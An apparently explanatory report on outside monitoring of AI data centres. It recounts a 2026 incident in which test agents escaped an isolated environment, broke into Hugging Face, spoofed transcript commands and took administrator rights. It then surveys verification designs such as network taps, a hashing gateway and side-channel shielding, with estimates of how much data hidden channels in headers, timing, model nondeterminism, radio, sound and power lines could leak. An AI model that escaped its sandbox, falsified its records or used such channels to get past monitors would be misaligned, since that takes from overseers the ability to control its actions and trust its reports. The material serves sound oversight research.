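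The tested defences helped only partly. Adding random text to each piece lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, and grouping tokens in fives lowered it for another from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting false packets had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic.

An observer could apply the same method to a hostile cluster's outside connection, but would first need many recordings whose topics are known. conman's staff could try to collect some by asking the AI questions, though it might answer them in a different rhythm than it uses with everyone else. The AI also doesn't need to send its messages token by token. McDonald and Bar Or mention a stronger defence, which is to send packets of equal size at a fixed rate whether or not there is anything to send. Chatbot providers have to weigh that against the extra bandwidth and the delay for their customers. A hostile cluster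 could probably accept both on a slow connection to the outside, but on the links between accelerators the extra packets would use capacity that the training needs.

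## Outside monitoring of AI data centres, 2023–2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer as well as write text. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Investigators had to work out what the agents had done, partly from records the agents had tried to falsify. conman's staff have much the same problem, except that OpenAI still controlled its hardware and could shut the agents down.

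### How the two companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it.

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 gives OpenAI's account. On 19 July, a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The companies made the connection only by comparing their records.

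OpenAI's tools had raised alarms weeks earlier. On 27 June, one detected a machine trying many network ports in turn. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after a server had failed, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator rights. They took the server offline and preserved its storage, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Responding faster to these alarms would probably have helped more than extra recordings.

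OpenAI also had logs from a web cache, a server that fetched web pages for some of the agents. One entry records an agent writing a file to a Hugging Face repository at 20:04 UTC on 26 May. The agents did not run this server, but its logs covered only the traffic that passed through it.

OpenAI's account of the detection and response does not mention port mirroring, packet captures or management controllers, so it is unclear whether the company had such records. A recorder on the external network links would probably have shown connections to Hugging Face, with their sizes and times, even if the contents were encrypted. Power readings would have shown little, because OpenAI had scheduled the test and a model probably draws much the same power whether it is solving its task or attacking another company.

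### Transcripts and the message board

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the agents' messages to one another and on about 1,300 transcripts, which list the agents' commands, the results and the agents' written reasoning.

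About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a server that stored software packages, often by putting the text into folder names. On 20 July, OpenAI copied some 20 million files and folders from the part of the server that the agents mainly used. METR used 1.2 million of those to assemble roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The messages consisted mostly of English words but were hard to understand without a lot of context.

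This evidence came from storage, and a snapshot of the server's volume would also have contained it. But some agents had gained administrator rights on the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. An earlier snapshot, kept where the agents could not reach it, might have shown whether they did.

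A more serious weakness of the transcripts is that at least 96 of them, about 7%, contain spoofed commands, where the transcript shows one command but the machine ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

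OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, unless OpenAI means only that nobody changed the logs after the system recorded them. Even then, the logs would not help an investigator much, because they would still contain the false results. If a hidden command had contacted another machine, a network tap could have recorded the traffic whatever the transcript showed.

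To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message copy and searched the transcripts for the command that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them, and it checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

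The researchers could not read so much material themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. It produced over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. An observer with a perfect recording of a large cluster would have the same difficulty, and should probably not use a copy of the suspect system to read the recording.

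METR also depended on OpenAI for data. It could ask for more but could not collect any directly from the company's systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that OpenAI had been forthcoming and that the removals did not affect its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after an accident.

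The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and outsiders to investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings. Both measures depend on the company's own records.

### Taps between accelerators

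Some researchers are working on ways to check an AI data centre without trusting the company or state that runs it. The checks are meant for international agreements that might, for example, require states to test powerful models before using them widely. The researchers call the operator the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier. The Verifier wants to know what the machines are doing, while the Prover wants to keep its models and its customers' data secret.

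Baker and colleagues give the Verifier two tasks. It has to check that the Prover's declared work is real and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three use security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power.

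The tap layer would work roughly like this:

1. The Prover declares which models, data and programs the cluster used.
2. Tamper-evident taps, which both sides have examined, intercept the data that accelerators send each other.
3. The taps keep random samples or process the data immediately.
4. A small computer cluster that both sides guard compares the intercepted data with what the declared work should have produced.

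If the Prover declares that it is only answering customers' questions, but the samples contain the large exchanges typical of training, the declaration is false. Less obvious cases are harder to judge, and Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to confirm from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the claimed work.

Power sensors could provide a separate check on the total. Suppose 1,024 accelerators are available for 30 days, giving 737,280 accelerator-hours. Power readings suggest they were busy for 730,000 of those hours, but reruns of samples show that the declared work needed only 660,000. The missing 70,000 hours could keep 97 accelerators busy all month. A Prover could explain the gap by claiming that its programs were inefficient, so the Verifier needs a good estimate of how fast they should run. Baker and colleagues count this among the unsolved problems too. They expect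 that a determined state could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until much more research is done.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, first published in April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues put the tap at an easier point. Their Secure Gateway Device would handle the north-south traffic, between the data centre and the outside world, but not the links between accelerators.

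There is far less data at the edge. One estimate is based on 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second for customers, with about 200 bytes sent per token. That comes to 40 GB per second, or 144 TB per hour. The 1,024 accelerators in the earlier example could send each other 184 PB per hour, more than a thousand times as much.

An answer on its way to a customer would pass through the gateway as follows.

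The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts customers' requests and encrypts the answers, so answers reach it as plain text. If the Prover also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway processes the encrypted data, and the Prover has to keep the keys for later checks.

**Cleaning the headers.** Every packet has a header, and the sender can freely choose some of the values in it, such as the port number that identifies a connection. If a sender uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, each new connection carries one hidden bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces such values and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still arrive.

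The new values must be random, because attackers can hijack connections whose values they can predict. But whoever picks the random values could hide messages in them, so both sides pick them together in a way that neither can steer. For example, the Prover might pick 0110 and the Verifier 1011. Each first sends the other a commitment, which fixes its number without revealing it. They then reveal the numbers and write 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101.

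The Prover could also send information through the gaps between packets, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a window of 10 milliseconds on a 100 Gb/s link, the Prover could still vary the number of packets per window between zero and about 625,000, which carries about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the number of packets per connection and their order, leaving the Prover little way to send information except through the times when connections open and close.

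The gateway hashes each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The Verifier cannot turn a hash back into text, but it could guess short texts and compare their hashes with the ones it receives. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so guessing a single token would be easy. Guessing is no longer practical if each hash covers 100 packets.

The Prover may fear that the hash processor leaks its data to the Verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything on the line to the Verifier, so it can confirm that the line carries only correct hashes. A device under the Prover's control also evens out the timing of the hashes, and the Verifier uses another splitter behind that device to check that it has not changed any of them. The arrangement needs no processor that both sides trust, but both have to trust the splitters and the physical layout.

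### Challenges and replays

Later, the Verifier picks a stored hash and asks the Prover to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the data centre sent one answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The Prover sends both questions and the recorded answers to a separate, secure facility, which runs the declared model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and calculates their hash. If the hashes match, the Verifier can conclude, without ever seeing the text, that the answers came from the declared model.

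The Verifier can't replay everything, so it picks hashes at random. If a share *p* of the records is false and the Verifier challenges *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3,200, the chance that every challenged record is honest is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the Verifier has about a 96% chance of detecting the cheating. The table gives the result for other values.

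| False records | 1,000 challenges | 3,200 challenges | 32,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 27% | 96% |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so for a given share of stolen traffic, 3,200 challenges work equally well in a small cluster and a huge one. But the same theft is a smaller share of the traffic in a larger data centre. At 40 gigabytes per second, the traffic in the example comes to about 3,456 TB a day. A stolen 1 TB model hidden in one day's traffic is 0.03% of it, and 3,200 challenges would have a 60% chance of finding it. If the thief spreads the model over 30 days and the Verifier makes only 3,200 challenges in that time, the chance drops to 3%.

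The Prover would have to store all the outgoing data, about 1,260 PB a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they consider less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The Verifier would need up to 200 PB to store a hash of every packet, but only 2 PB to store one for every 100 packets.

### What the gateway would miss

The formula assumes that every false record fails its replay. In practice, language models often give slightly different results when the same question runs on different hardware or alongside different questions. The Verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a Prover can hide data in them. Using another team's measurements, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover can hide 0.1 bits per token this way. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB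 model in just over two days.

This is a worst case, in which the Prover uses the whole data centre and controls every answer, but it is still by far the largest leak left in the design. Making the replays exact would fix it. That is already possible in many cases if the hardware, software and grouping of questions are the same, so the Prover would have to record all three.

Some outgoing data, such as the temperature of an accelerator or the exact time of an event, can't be replayed. A Prover could encode messages in such numbers. The gateway would pass the numbers on, and an agreement would have to limit how many a data centre may send.

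Undeclared work whose results stay inside is a larger gap. The Prover could secretly train a model and keep it in the data centre, or run a long calculation and send out only "yes" or "no", a single bit that no gateway can reliably stop. Cankaya and colleagues expect frequent replays to show that the cluster had no time for hidden work, but this is convincing only if the declared work kept the accelerators busy. If half their capacity was declared idle, the Verifier would need power readings or taps inside the cluster to know how that half was used. The team says it will describe internal taps in a later paper.

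The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages into the data centre, because customers can write whatever they like in their questions.

All of this work was designed for a Prover that wants to look compliant. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, but conman's AI is not party to any agreement and could ignore a challenge.

### Radio, sound and power cables

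The gateway is useful only if data cannot leave the data centre another way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines those other routes. It assumes that the Prover may hide transmitters in its own servers but wants to avoid being caught. The Prover's need to avoid detection helps the Verifier, because one discovery is enough to expose the cheating.

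Signals can travel by many routes. Researchers have sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using only the radio signals from ordinary memory chips. Others have sent 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel using special sound transmitters. Power cables, cooling pipes and the water in them can also carry signals.

MIRI would tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years to send at 5 kilobits per second. This limit would apply to each rack or group of racks that the Verifier encloses. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have about 174 groups of the size in MIRI's example. If all of them leaked 5 kilobits per second and the Prover could collect the signals in one place, the same model would get out in about a week. The outer walls of the building would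 have to prevent that.

The calculation behind the defences is the Shannon–Hartley theorem. It gives the highest rate *C* at which a channel can carry data, from the width *B* of its frequency band and the ratio of signal power *S* to noise power *N*:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

A Verifier can weaken a radio signal with metal walls or add noise with a jammer. To limit a radio band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Filters alone are not enough for power cables, because commercial filters let through frequencies of up to several kilohertz. If signal and noise are equally strong in a band 10 kilohertz wide, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second, and the 64 cables of one group can carry 640 kilobits per second. MIRI would also add noise to the cables, which it expects to cut the leak to tens of bits per second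 per cable.

Other parts of the design are simpler. An air gap between racks stops sound from travelling through their frames. Cooling water falls through air into a tank, and the gap interrupts any signal in the water. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled through the floor.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1 to 0.5%, with an upper limit of 1%. This does not include guards or inspections, which could cost much more. Inspectors might have to take racks apart to find hidden transmitters, and may destroy the racks. By the formula for random challenges, if 1% of the racks contain a transmitter, inspectors who take apart ten racks have only about a 10% chance of finding one, even if they never overlook anything. For a 95% chance, they would have to take apart 299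 racks, worth about $1.2 billion. Cheaper inspections would have to find most of the cheating, or the fear of discovery would have to prevent it.

The author spent three weeks on the study and has not built a prototype. The author was also unsure about the price of the power filters, which are probably the largest expense. The low leak rate of 5 kilobits per second would not help much yet, because a Prover might hide 40 megabits per second, 8,000 times as much, in the answers its models send out.

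### What exists so far

Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues report a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A single 100 Gb/s link would need a device about 2,500 times as fast. They argue that this is a matter of engineering, because others have already built most of the parts.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning of headers and timing | Research devices that handle 100 Gb/s | A device that two rivals can both check |
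| Taps and fast hashing | Commercial hardware, some of it in use at the German stock exchange to time trades | The complete gateway |
| Exact replays | Software that repeats results exactly under fixed conditions | Replays of a real data centre's traffic |
| Taps between accelerators | Proposals | Suitable taps and a proven method of analysis |
| Defences against radio, sound and power-line signals | Commercial filters and metal enclosures | A test around working AI racks |

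Stock exchanges are a useful precedent because some traders try to hide what they are doing, and regulators need complete records with exact times. But unlike a trader, who does not own the exchange's building, a Prover owns the data centre and may have years to prepare it before the first inspector arrives.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one server that answers questions, one gateway and one server for the replays. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months, and the parts to cost less than the team. Such a test could show whether the hashes match and whether the gateway slows the service, but not whether specialists could get data past the gateway or out of a guarded building. Cankaya and colleagues want experts to try this before anyone relies on the design.
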